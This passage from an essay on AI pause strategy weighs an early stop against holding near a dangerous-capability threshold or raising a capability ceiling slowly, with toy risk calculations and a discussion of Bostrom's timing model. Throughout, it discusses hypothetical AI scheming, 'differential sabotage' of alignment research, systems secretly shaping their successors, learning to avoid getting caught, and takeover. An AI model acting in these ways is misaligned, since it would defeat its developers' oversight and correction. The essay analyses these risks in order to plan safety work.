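A project that stopped now would also be in a better position than one that stopped in 2019 or 2023, because it would have GPT-6-class systems to experiment on. Some opponents of a pause compare aligning advanced AI today to making jet airliners safe in the age of propeller planes. One advocate of halting answered that nobody has made the propeller planes safe yet. Researchers still have a lot to learn from current models, even if some problems appear only in stronger ones, as supporters of a later stop maintain.

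### A project can lift a stop but cannot undo an overshoot

A project that stops at 166 can resume if it finds that it needs stronger systems, but one that goes too far and loses control may not get a second chance.

Critics of a pause ask how anyone would know when to end it. Its advocates answer that a project that continues also has to know whether its next step is safe, and that having survived so far is weak evidence that it is. The advocates are right that both projects need a test, but the one that continues also learns from the stronger systems it builds, so it has more evidence than its own survival.

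A project can resume development after a stop, but it does not get the time back. If it has three years and spends two of them at 166, it has one left for work at 178. Katja Grace, in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, describes people who want to wait because they believe an early pause would waste a limited supply of "pausing credit". She doubts this. She may be right about a treaty, where it is a political question whether a successful pause would win or lose support for a longer one. But a project with a fixed number of years does have limited credit. It can still begin with a short stop and resume development if it learns little, which would use up months rather than all its extra time.

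Belrose had a different reason to doubt that a stop was reversible. She expected an effective worldwide pause to need something like a world government, and she put the chance of tyranny if a pause succeeded at about 30 to 40%. She put the chance of a catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2%, which is at most a fifteenth as likely. One of her opponents answered that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had worked fairly well without a world government. Both her numbers are guesses, and the gap is so wide mainly because the second is so low. It is far below the 15% that Kokotajlo gives for a world that follows his plan.

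### Whether the danger or the help comes first

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes cases by whether AI becomes dangerous before or after it greatly speeds up research. If the danger comes first, a project must stop early, because stopping later would add risk and hardly speed up research. If the research speedup comes first, a project that stops too early gives up research it could have done safely.

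Kwa thinks current evidence mostly rules out the danger coming first. Another participant in the discussion replied that his own best guess was that it would come first. Today's systems may be harmless, he wrote, but that is no evidence that a system able to double the pace of the alignment research that matters would be harmless too.

Kwa answered that AI was improving at research skills such as programming and mathematics faster than it was becoming misaligned or better at covert sabotage. He argued that both misalignment and sabotage ability would have to jump suddenly for AI to be seriously dangerous by the time it doubled the pace. Nobody had found a law by which misalignment predictably worsens as models improve. He acknowledged that there were no good tests of alignment and that developers might at any time switch to systems that reason in a form people cannot read. He would change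 his mind if AI stopped getting better at judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing (research taste) while its misbehaviour became more frequent or serious.

They had this exchange before most of the systems of 2026 existed. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic has not caused a catastrophe, which somewhat supports Kwa, although the other participant was asking about alignment research. The models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, which may indicate poor research taste. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had highly publicised alignment failures this year. This evidence falls short of what Kwa said would change his mind, but "mostly ruled out" now looks too strong.

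Kwa also describes a case in which the order matters less. People might still have to do safety research, because its results are hard to verify, even after AI has automated the work of making AI more capable. A project would then gain little by waiting for better AI helpers.

### Spending the years when research is slowest

The most serious objection to stopping early is that the project spends its extra time when a year of research achieves the least. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI doubles the pace of alignment research at today's level and multiplies it by ten just below dangerous capability. Three years would then produce six years' worth of research at today's level and thirty years' worth at the higher level.

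Advocates of stopping early can dispute the tenfold speedup. Much of alignment research lacks a mechanical test of success, so the same system might speed up capability research tenfold and alignment research only threefold. The later years would still be more productive (nine years' worth of alignment research against six), but the difference might not justify keeping far more dangerous systems running. If the tenfold figure is right for alignment too, and the project can contain the systems, the objection to stopping early is very hard to answer.

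### The jump after a restart

The other main objection is that stopping early leads to a sudden jump in capability later. While a project is not training stronger models, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better methods, which creates unused potential called an overhang. When training resumes, the project can use all of it at once and make years' worth of progress in a few months. In 2023, Belrose gave the risk of such a fast takeoff as one of her reasons for opposing a pause.

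The potential could build up quickly. A commenter on *AI 2040* guessed that hardware and software each improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At the lower rate, each improves about fourfold in three years, so the same money would buy about 16 times as much effective computing for training, compared with about 63 times at the higher rate. If the stop covers new methods as well as new models, and the ban holds, only hardware improves, and the lower figure falls from 16 to about four.

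One of Belrose's opponents agreed that a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said that nobody was proposing this. A project without rivals is especially well placed to avoid it, because it can train a slightly larger model, test it and then decide whether to train the next. The overhang is much more dangerous if an agreement collapses, because every country would then have the same stockpile of chips and ideas and a strong reason to use it first.

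Yudkowsky and Soares would limit the overhang by banning research into new methods. But they also expect that people who study existing models would learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learned enough to align it. This weakens the case for stopping early, because a stopped project would spend much of its time studying existing models, and its safety research could add to the overhang.

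Some readers of the scenario *AI 2040* suggested dismantling the factories and machines that make advanced chips. One of its authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a hidden project with, say, 100,000 chips. Such a project would matter much more if the world had given up most of its other chips, and it might make its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient while negotiations over a restart dragged on.

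Holding near the threshold also creates an overhang, since chips and ideas accumulate during a freeze at any level. A project that resumes from 178 could pass the danger level in a single step, while one that resumes from 166 has 14 points to notice that it is climbing too fast. The overhang therefore counts less against an early stop than against a hold. It is also a reason to prefer a rising ceiling, which uses the improvements as they arrive.

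### When an early stop would be the best choice

With a time budget of a few years, stopping early is the best choice if going higher would help little with alignment or create a danger that the project could not contain. It would help little if AI speeds up only the work whose results are easy to check. The project would face that danger if systems become dangerous before they become very useful, or if nobody can locate the threshold well enough to stay below it. Stopping early also requires that the researchers have several years of worthwhile work to do on existing models and that the project keep control of the restart. Someone who expects AI to speed up alignment research several times over while people can still contain it should save most of the years for later.

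The case for stopping early is stronger with a time budget of several decades, because the project could spend years at today's level of capability and still have plenty of time for a later hold. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs that much time and a lasting agreement.

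## What speaks for holding near the threshold or climbing to it slowly

In the fourth essay of his series, Carlsmith argues that developers should use AI systems for safety work as heavily as they can, a strategy he calls "AI for AI safety". He starts from two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help build stronger AI systems, which are better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, developers use systems they can still run safely to improve their safeguards, their judgement of risk and their ability to hold back. These improvements let them safely run stronger systems, which speed up the safety work further.

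Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. If alignment research continues to depend on human labour while capabilities research does not, he expects that developers will quickly end up with systems they cannot control, unless they hold back for a long time.

A race-free project can hold back for a long time, so this warning applies to it less than to a company in a race.

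AI help could also give the project more time. Carlsmith mentions AI systems that find security holes, forecast risks, negotiate agreements and design ways to verify compliance. He thinks AI may become useful for coordination at a lower level of capability than for alignment research. A project that depends on a treaty might therefore stop early for a while, use its systems to strengthen the treaty, and then climb to the level where its systems are good at alignment research.

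### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

Carlsmith calls the best capability range for this work the "sweet spot". AI systems in this range can radically improve safety, if people can get them to do that work, and have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the safeguards in place. The range ends at the dangerous-capability threshold for loss of control, so holding just below that threshold is an attempt to stay in the upper part of the sweet spot. AI can also help build the safeguards that raise the threshold.

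Carlsmith sketches a five-step strategy in which a developer reaches the sweet spot, stays there as long as possible, learns to get useful safety work out of its systems, does a great deal of that work, and hopes that things are a lot better afterwards.

The "spicy zone" above the sweet spot is where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger there is greater if a few systems could easily disempower humanity than if many would have to cooperate to do it. Carlsmith expects any developer that goes on to build superintelligence to enter this zone, because he doubts that people can make a superintelligence safe just by limiting its options.

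Carlsmith is unsure that anyone will benefit from a sweet spot. AI systems might become able to take over before they become very useful, or developers might pass through the range too fast to use it. A project without rivals can mostly avoid the second problem by stopping, but stopping doesn't solve the first. Carlsmith's fifth essay gives some reason to worry less about the first. He expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. That ability would therefore probably exist by the time control is lost, but it might arrive only shortly before.

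Carlsmith also admits that his argument for saving restraint until the sweet spot is not decisive. He writes that plans that involve "racing to the brink of destruction" and braking at the last moment deserve scepticism because the braking may never happen. A project without rivals faces less pressure to keep going, but its staff will still want to see what the next model can do. A short early stop would show whether the project's leaders can enforce a stop.

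John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Carlsmith's categories describe the worries people voice about AI, which may not match the problems that real systems will pose. He also found "safe range" ambiguous, because the most capable system a company could run safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than the one it would actually run safely. Carlsmith replied that he had noted this difference and preferred a simpler model. The difference matters for a hold, since a project that chooses its level by what a perfectly run organisation could handle will probably end up above its own threshold.

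### The argument for pausing at Min-H

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C, which they call a rough draft, justifies pausing at Min-H only loosely. Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. Systems at Min-H would work much faster than people, so people should hand over to them once they are aligned and good at safety research.
2. Aligning them takes a lot of research, and a late pause gets the most research out of a fixed number of months.
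3. A late pause also gives researchers a more relevant system to study.
4. With the expected control measures, the risk of catastrophe before Min-H is fairly low compared with the risk after it.

Greenblatt and Larsen do not state the fourth step outright, but the argument fails without it, because the harm from a dangerous climb could outweigh the benefit of the extra research.

Whether the fourth step holds depends partly on a second capability level in the roadmap, Max-C. This is the highest level at which people can still control AI systems without measures so burdensome that the systems are no longer worth using. Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to lie above Min-H, but they are uncertain. If it lies below, a project that pauses at Min-H is already in the spicy zone.

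They also wrote for a leader with only 1 to 12 months to spend, who hardly has time to stop twice. Their exception for a large lead, which also allows an earlier pause, covers a project without rivals. But the earlier pause needs its own justification, because a month at Min-H produces more research than a month at a lower level, however much time the project has. An earlier pause makes sense if the project already has enough months at Min-H that a few more would add little, or if it needs the pause to make the rest of the climb safer. A project with six years might meet both conditions, but one with six months could not easily meet either.

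### Reasons to stop sooner or go further

The clearest reason to stop below Min-H is that control measures may fail before that level. A developer could pause at the last point where it is confident of controlling its systems and work on safeguards before going on. Greenblatt and Larsen argue against this on the grounds that time is short, but that reason is much weaker for a project without rivals.

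They give several reasons for going past Min-H without a handoff. One is that the AI systems' limited ability might be what holds the research back. They doubt this, because as long as people keep the systems under control, people have to understand the research well enough to know that it is correct. Smarter systems would produce results faster than people could check them and would then have to wait.

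If human understanding is already the bottleneck somewhat below Min-H, the research speedup levels off there, and a project loses less by holding at a lower level. A long time budget would then also help in a way that stronger AI cannot, by giving people more time to understand the work.

A developer might also go further if it had a method it trusted to prevent scheming above Min-H but had not finished preparing for a handoff. (A scheming system pretends to be aligned while pursuing goals of its own.) Or it might be aiming for something other than a handoff, such as making people smarter. The roadmap's preferred route to that is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The roadmap includes a guess, made with very low confidence, that a huge, well-funded effort using fairly powerful AI could achieve this in three to five years. Greenblatt and Larsen consider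 emulation almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months. A race-free project with a decade would have time to try, and even a three-year project might make a start.

Other researchers would hold at about the same level for longer. One commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success at AI safety would involve, wanted more than three years before anyone needs to build substantially superhuman systems. The AI systems that replace human researchers during those years would have to outcompete top experts overall. Ideally they would be faster and know more than the experts but be noticeably less clever, since that would presumably make them easier to keep safe.

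### Learning from advanced systems

Some supporters of a late stop make a stronger claim than the third step of the Min-H argument. They think people can learn to align advanced AI only by working with advanced AI, because weaker systems do not have the problems that matter.

Carlsmith observes that once purely theoretical ideas about deceptive AI and about supervising AI have become easier to test because AI has improved. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan for preventing scheming relies heavily on experiments with stand-ins for the systems they fear. The roadmap includes a low-confidence guess that half the value of these experiments comes from AI systems that scheme more or less naturally, perhaps after researchers have arranged the training to make it likelier. In this guess, a third comes from looser analogies, such as a model that expresses conservative views only when it is confident that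 the user is conservative, and the last sixth comes from models directly trained to act like schemers.

The analogies and the directly trained models do not need an especially strong system, so by this guess a project that stopped today could get about half of the value. Natural schemers presumably become more informative as they become more capable, which is a reason to do the rest of the work at a higher capability level.

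### A ceiling that rises

During a hold, researchers study systems at one capability level for years, whereas a rising ceiling would let them study a series of stronger ones. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues for brakes that policymakers can adjust as evidence comes in, rather than a single pause of fixed length. He is not sure that anyone should slow AI down, but he thinks people should know how.

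His central idea is the "critical window", the range of capability just below the dangerous level, where preparation achieves the most. He argues that a slowdown should increase the time spent in this window, and that a short pause before it does not. In the earlier example, a project at 166 that pauses for six months and then climbs at its old pace still takes six months to go from 173 to 180. If better chips and methods build up during the pause and the project then climbs at 21 points a year, it covers that stretch in four months. The pause then delays the danger by two months overall, but the project spends two fewer months in the critical window.

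A ceiling that keeps rising through the window avoids this. It also works better when people don't know where the window is, since a pause that comes too early prevents them from learning more about its location. Researchers may also learn most of what they can from systems at one level and then need slightly stronger ones to make further progress. Carlsmith sees a related drawback in relying on restraint, since the safety loop also stalls when it stops gaining access to better AI.

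Finally, a rising ceiling leaves a smaller overhang. felipecalerof worries about overhang mainly because it makes a limit harder to enforce. As reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, more groups can afford it, and each stands to gain more by breaking the rules. This matters for a project that depends on a treaty, but a project with no rivals can ignore it.

He would apply the brake to all the computing power that companies use for research and development, and cap single training runs as a backstop. By one estimate, for one company in one year, final training runs take about a tenth of that computing power. Much of the rest goes into experiments, where most new methods come from. Companies could earn a higher limit by getting a safety case approved, which would give them a reason to invest in safety research.

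The argument against short early pauses does not apply to a near-threshold hold, because the hold takes place inside the window. In the earlier table, the hold gave three and a half years between 173 and 180, while an evenly rising ceiling gave two. But a project could also climb to 173 in six months at the normal pace and then go up by two points a year. It would still reach 180 after four years, and it would spend as long between 173 and 180 as the hold does. Its systems would be somewhat weaker than in the hold for most of that time, at about 176.5 on average against nearly 178, so they would help less and be less dangerous. In return, its researchers would see a new level every few months.

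A full pause can still be the better choice. felipecalerof lists four conditions that favour one:

- Harm jumps suddenly as capability rises.
- Preparation is not much more productive near the danger than far from it.
- Nothing gives reliable warning that dangerous capabilities are close.
- The preparation takes so long that even a slow climb would not leave enough time.

He also thinks the best policy may combine the two, with a slow approach to the window, a pause inside it and then slow growth again. *AI 2040*'s Plan A has a similar shape. Even that pace would be very disruptive. According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans in the scenario are still in paid work by the mid-2030s.

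### Checking the helpers' work

Holding near the threshold and climbing slowly both depend on AI helpers whose research people can trust. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody would be able to check that research. In his fifth essay, Carlsmith answers that this depends on the kind of research. Some work can be judged by a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, where humanity has a good record of judging results by running further experiments and seeing whether the predictions hold.

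He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which includes overall safety strategies, theories of how intelligent agents behave, and alignment proposals that nobody can test yet. Here people can only think and argue, as in philosophy, and they often disagree for a long time.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to make conceptual research easier to check. Thousands of automated researchers could test different ways of supervising AI, such as splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones that people and AI systems can handle, or training AI to reproduce the verdicts of a slow and expensive review. They could also study models' internals to learn whether a system that works honestly on checkable tasks also does so when nobody can check. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI that does alignment research at the level of top experts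 without needing major, untestable conceptual advances.

He admits that this kind of supervision may have limits. A large team of untrained people probably could not assess new work in string theory, even if someone divided the task into small pieces. But his target is research at the level of the best human experts, which other experts should be able to assess. Even this is difficult, because alignment researchers disagree about which existing human work is good. They also usually have reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get it right, and they may not have that assurance with an AI.

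A project without rivals can give its reviewers more time and put off acting on conceptual work they cannot agree on. This makes mistakes less likely but reduces the research speedup.

### Helpers that do not want to help

Checking AI systems' alignment research gets harder if the systems want it to fail. A misaligned system might do excellent work on making AI more capable but poor work on alignment, because success at alignment would threaten its goals. Carlsmith calls this "differential sabotage". If a project used its speedup on capabilities research to estimate how much its safety research was benefiting, the estimate would then be too high.

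Rogero (2025) argues in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* that any AI able to solve alignment would also notice that its own goals differ from its makers' and ask why it should help them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he had never assumed such AIs would be unaware of this. Like Greenblatt, he expects developers to get useful work out of them anyway.

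Greenblatt conceded more, writing that systems that outdo the top experts in all the relevant fields would be a serious threat and hard to control while still getting useful work from them. Such systems could probably take over without becoming any more capable if people deployed them widely for several years without strong safeguards. But he thinks it reasonably likely that they would not scheme at all, even without a special effort to prevent it. He also expects misaligned systems under control to do part of the safety research, enough for people to align the systems that eventually do all of it.

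That is a more modest role than the phrase "automated alignment research" suggests. A project that holds its systems below the dangerous level should probably plan for them to help its researchers a great deal but not replace them. Greenblatt's worry about several years of careless deployment also matters more to a long hold than to a pause of a few months, because the project has to keep up strong safeguards the whole time.

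Greenblatt and Larsen think the most important danger before a handoff is that a misaligned system secretly shapes the goals of its successors, and the second is sabotage of safety research. Good monitoring and independent checks reduce both dangers. But if developers catch a system in the act and train the behaviour away, they may only teach it to avoid getting caught. Greenblatt and Larsen would consider doing this in a desperate rush. A project without rivals would have time to stop using the system, study what went wrong and train a replacement in a different way.

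### Whether the lessons carry over

A project might succeed in aligning systems near the threshold and still fail with much stronger ones. Simon Lermen, replying to Rogero, compared alignment to digging at a site where nobody knows what lies underground. Enough labour will clear the site if it is all sand, but if there is bedrock below, progress will require breakthroughs of genius, and no amount of work by human-level AI will be enough. Lermen thinks bedrock is more likely. In that case, a project that held near the threshold could produce an impressive amount of research for years without getting closer to a solution.

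Greenblatt's answer rests on his more modest aim of aligning only the first systems capable of a handoff and letting them align slightly stronger ones. He asks less of those first systems than Rogero does. They would have to try hard to do what people intend, even on work that is difficult to check, but would not need to share all human values.

Rogero thinks nobody can engineer specific goals into an AI, and that this basic problem is the same for weak systems as for strong ones. In his view, thoroughly aligning even a weak system would take such a deep understanding of how minds work that most of it would carry over to superintelligence, though he would not rely on that alone. So he mainly doubts that a hold would achieve alignment in his sense, and has less doubt that the results would carry over if it did. Greenblatt's lower standard is easier to meet, but it leaves more for the later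 systems to solve.

Carlsmith accepts that research at the level of top experts might never be enough. In that case he would turn to enhanced human researchers, or not build superintelligence at all. He thinks automated research could still help by producing evidence that the problem is this hard.

With a rising ceiling, researchers could test part of this at each step by predicting how the next system would behave and then checking the prediction. They would learn how well their methods carry over while they could still correct mistakes. But they could not practise the step from the sweet spot into the spicy zone beforehand. Every system they had studied until then would have lacked a real option of taking over, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how a system with that option would behave.

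## Calculating where an extra year buys the most safety

Advocates of stopping early and of holding just below dangerous capability disagree about how much useful research a year produces at each capability level, how dangerous that year is, and how much research it takes to make far more capable systems safe. A small calculation can combine these three estimates and show which matters most. The example below uses invented inputs.

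### Ten years and two levels

The project in the example faces two kinds of risk. Standing risk is the chance of catastrophe per year from staying at a given level of capability, for example if a system escapes or a thief copies it. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe when the project moves on to far more capable systems. Alignment research lowers the transition risk, but each year spent on it exposes the project to another year of standing risk.

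One unit of progress is what today's researchers would achieve in a year without AI if all their results were correct and still applied to the far more capable systems. A year at a given capability level then adds the research speedup multiplied by the trusted share, which is the fraction of the output that people can trust and that will still apply later.

| | Early level | Near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
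| Research speedup | 2 | 10 |
| Trusted share | 65% | 50% |
| Progress per year | 1.3 units | 5 units |
| Standing risk per year | 0.1% | 1% |

The project has ten years. Its transition risk would be 50% if it moved on today, and the risk halves with every 10 units of progress. If the project spends all ten years at the early level, the calculation has four steps:

1. Progress is 10 × 1.3 = 13 units.
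2. Thirteen units make 1.3 halvings, so the transition risk falls to 50% × 0.5^1.3 = 20.3%.
3. The chance of getting through the ten years is 0.999^10 = 99.0%.
4. The chance of coming through both the wait and the transition is 99.0% × 79.7% = 78.9%.

Ten years near the threshold produce 50 units, or five halvings, which cut the transition risk to 1.6%. But the project has only a 0.99^10 = 90.4% chance of getting through the ten years, so its chance of getting through both the wait and the transition is 89.0%. It faces most of its danger during the wait, whereas a project that stops early faces most of it at the end.

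Splitting the ten years between the two levels does slightly better than spending them all at either one. With three years at the early level and seven near the threshold, the project makes 38.9 units of progress and its transition risk is 3.4%. Its overall chance of avoiding both the standing risk and the transition risk is 89.8%, the highest for any split into whole years. Each year moved from the early level to near the threshold adds about 0.9 percentage points of standing risk. The first year moved cuts the transition risk by 4.6 points and the seventh cuts it by 1.0, but the eighth cuts it by only 0.8, which is less than the standing risk it adds.

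If the standing risk near the threshold is more than about 2.2% a year, ten early years are better than ten years near the threshold. At 2.2%, ten years of either kind give a 79% chance, but six early years and four near the threshold give 84%. Spending at least one year near the threshold is worth the danger until the standing risk there passes about 5.5% a year.

### Changing the inputs

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

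| Changed input | All early | All near the threshold | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 89% | 90% (7 years near) |
| Transition risk halves every 5 units | 91% | 90% | 95% (3 years near) |
| Transition risk halves every 20 units | 67% | 82% | 82% (10 years near) |
| Trusted share near the threshold is 25% | 79% | 82% | 82% (9 years near) |
| Trusted share near the threshold is 80% | 79% | 90% | 93% (5 years near) |
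| Standing risk near the threshold is 2.2% | 79% | 79% | 84% (4 years near) |
| The project has 3 years | 62% | 80% | 80% (3 years near) |
| The project has 20 years | 90% | 82% | 92% (3 years near) |

If alignment is easier and the risk halves every 5 units, the project needs less time near the threshold. Harder alignment calls for more time there, but only up to a point. If the risk halves only every 300 units, ten early years give a 51% chance and ten years near the threshold give 50%, because research achieves so little at either level that holding near the threshold mostly adds danger. Simon Lermen expects roughly this case when he says that alignment has bedrock under the sand.

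The share of work people can trust matters as much as the speedup, because the calculation multiplies them. If people could trust less than about 20% of the work done near the threshold, a tenfold speedup would yield fewer than 2 useful units a year, and ten early years would be better than ten near the threshold. Better checking also lets the project leave sooner. If it raises the trusted share from 50% to 80%, the best number of years near the threshold falls from seven to five.

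The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats each year at a level as equally productive, and it ignores that early research on safeguards could make the later hold less dangerous. It also assumes that the project knows it has ten years, in which case the order of the years makes no difference. But if a project starts with its three early years and something ends the delay after year six, it will have had only three years near the threshold. Its chance of coming through is then 84%, compared with 88% if it had spent all six years there. A project that is unsure how long it has should therefore save fewer of its productive years for last.

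### What limits the number of years

A ten-year delay would most plausibly come from a treaty, and treaties end. Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten cites the START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one lapsed in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years.

Hidden chips also limit how much extra time is available. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. One country might put the remaining 1.5% into a secret programme, which would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

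Training also takes less computing power over time. A system that needs a city-sized data centre today might later need only the computers of a university department, and inspectors could not find every site that small. Alexander expects this to become a serious problem within a few decades. Preventing it could require authoritarian measures or slowing the whole economy.

The last limit on delay comes from dangers other than AI. Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics among the problems that could get worse during a delay and that advanced AI might help to solve. As research lowers the risk from AI, these other risks accumulate, until waiting longer does more harm than good. He guesses that this limit alone would allow decades of delay, but not centuries.

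A project with no rivals at all would not have to worry about treaties or hidden chips at first. But as training got cheaper, rivals would eventually appear, and the project would face the other dangers just as everyone else would.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom does not assume a fixed number of extra years. His model treats waiting as harmful in itself, because people keep dying of old age and diseases that a well-aligned superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

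He starts by assuming that people alive today have 40 years left on average, or a death rate of 2.5% a year. After a successful launch of superintelligence, the rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and people can expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies. Under these assumptions, an immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97%.

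Waiting makes a launch safer. Bostrom writes p for the chance of failure today, m₀ and m₁ for the death rates before and after a successful launch, and r for the continuous rate at which research reduces the chance of failure. Expected lifespan is then highest if the launch happens after

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if this number is negative. Up to that date, another year of research improves the odds at launch by more than enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Suppose that the chance of failure starts at 50% and research reduces it by 5% a year, which makes r about 0.051. The best launch date is then 8.8 years away, when the chance of failure is still 32%.

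Bostrom then lets the pace of research vary. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, a term he does not define precisely. Researchers can study only weaker systems in this phase, so progress is moderate. Once AGI exists, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as researchers run out of easier problems.

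| Phase | Length | Yearly cut in the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | No end | 2% |

If the chance of failure is 50% when AGI arrives, it falls to 35% by the end of Phase 2a and 26% by the end of Phase 2b. It falls more slowly in Phase 2c, to 20% after five more years.

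In this version, Bostrom also discounts future benefits by 3% a year and assumes that a year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as one now. He gives extra years less value for people who already expect to live very long, using a standard risk-aversion function with a curvature of 0.26.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the optimal pause between the arrival of AGI and its full deployment for eight scenarios. In the four shown here, research cuts the chance of failure by 5% a year in both Phase 1 and Phase 2c. The percentages in the top row are the chance of failure if the launch happened today.

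| Years until AGI exists | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Three lengths keep coming up because they mark the ends of phases. Phase 2a ends after 3.6 months, Phase 2b after 1.3 years and Phase 2c after 6.3 years. Research slows down at the end of each phase, so waiting longer may no longer be worthwhile.

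These results take the arrival date of AGI as given. Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. If the chance of failure today is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, whether AGI would otherwise have taken 5, 10 or 20 years. At 5%, the pause shrinks to 3.6 months. At 80%, the best launch date is 7.2 years from now, and at 95% it is 10 years.

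In the scenario where AGI would normally take 20 years and the chance of failure today is 50%, a project that cannot speed up launches after almost 21 years with about a 10% chance of failure. A project that can speed up launches after 1.3 years with a 26% chance. The earlier launch is better because about 40% of the people alive today would die of other causes during the longer wait.

Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

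### Comparing the two calculations

In the invented example, a year near the threshold cuts the transition risk by 29% and an early year cuts it by 9%. Bostrom assumes similar rates, 25% for Phase 2b and 5% or 10% for Phase 1. The main difference is that research near the threshold stays that productive for all ten years in the example, but slows to the pace of Phase 1 after 1.3 years in Bostrom's model.

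Suppose we put his phases into the example, with the slower rates, and treat Phase 2 as time near the threshold. The chance of coming through safely is then 69% with ten years at the early level, 73% with ten years near the threshold, and 81% with 1.3 years near the threshold and 8.7 at the early level. Once the burst is over, holding produces no more than stopping early does and is ten times as dangerous. The best length for a hold therefore depends on both how strong the burst is and how long it lasts.

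Bostrom's project pauses after it has built AGI but before it deploys it widely, so his pause is not quite the same as holding just below dangerous capability. His main model also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so the system itself poses no risk during the pause. He does test a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, by doubling the death rate from 2.5% to 5% a year. With AGI available today, this shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the chance of failure is 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years if it is 80%.

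People die of old age and disease at the same rate wherever the project waits, so their deaths are a reason to wait for less time but don't affect which level is better for any given year of waiting. This is true even though the death rate that Bostrom normally uses, 2.5% a year, is higher than the standing risk of a hold in the example.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom's results depend heavily on his choice of a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive today. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, extinction is far worse than the deaths of the present generation because it prevents all later lives. Earlier models of the problem, such as Binder's, which weighs accumulating background risk against the one-off risk of launch, mostly took the impersonal view. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even a very long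 delay could be justified if it made extinction less likely. He has left an impersonal analysis for later work, which he says he may never write.

One reader of the paper suggested testing how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case above, where the chance of failure starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch could then wait nearly 22 years instead of 8.8, and the chance of failure at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

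In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people alive today care about more than their own well-being. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives but thinks it largely cancels out, since the young care about their parents as the old care about their grandchildren. Häggström answers that he cares about generations not yet born, whom the model leaves out. He expects most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

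Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he considers the agreement of a solid majority a reasonable condition for taking such a risk.

Häggström's harshest criticism is about how people will use the paper. Because Bostrom says he is only exploring the person-affecting view, he can say he is not recommending the paper's conclusions. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and says Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the other. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper as a guide, and that it will encourage Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had not yet called for a slowdown, to go faster.

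Bostrom has answered similar complaints in the online discussion of his paper. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, though he does not claim it is correct, and he wants to work out what each part implies separately. He also said that governments put far more weight on their living citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. Most budgets do reflect this, but it doesn't follow that voters would be indifferent to human extinction, as the model assumes.

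Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom says the chance of failure could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be about as good as doing nothing in the simplest version of the model. Bostrom replied that this version shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later versions include some aversion to risk but still allow launches at a 26% chance of failure.

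Other readers thought he had neglected the possibility of extending life without superintelligence. He does include a scenario in which, as soon as AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely, the death rate falls to the level he expects after a successful launch. In that scenario, with AGI available today and a 50% chance of failure, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. The critics object that he never estimates how likely this scenario is. The short pauses in his main results depend on the assumption that no such life extension is on the way.

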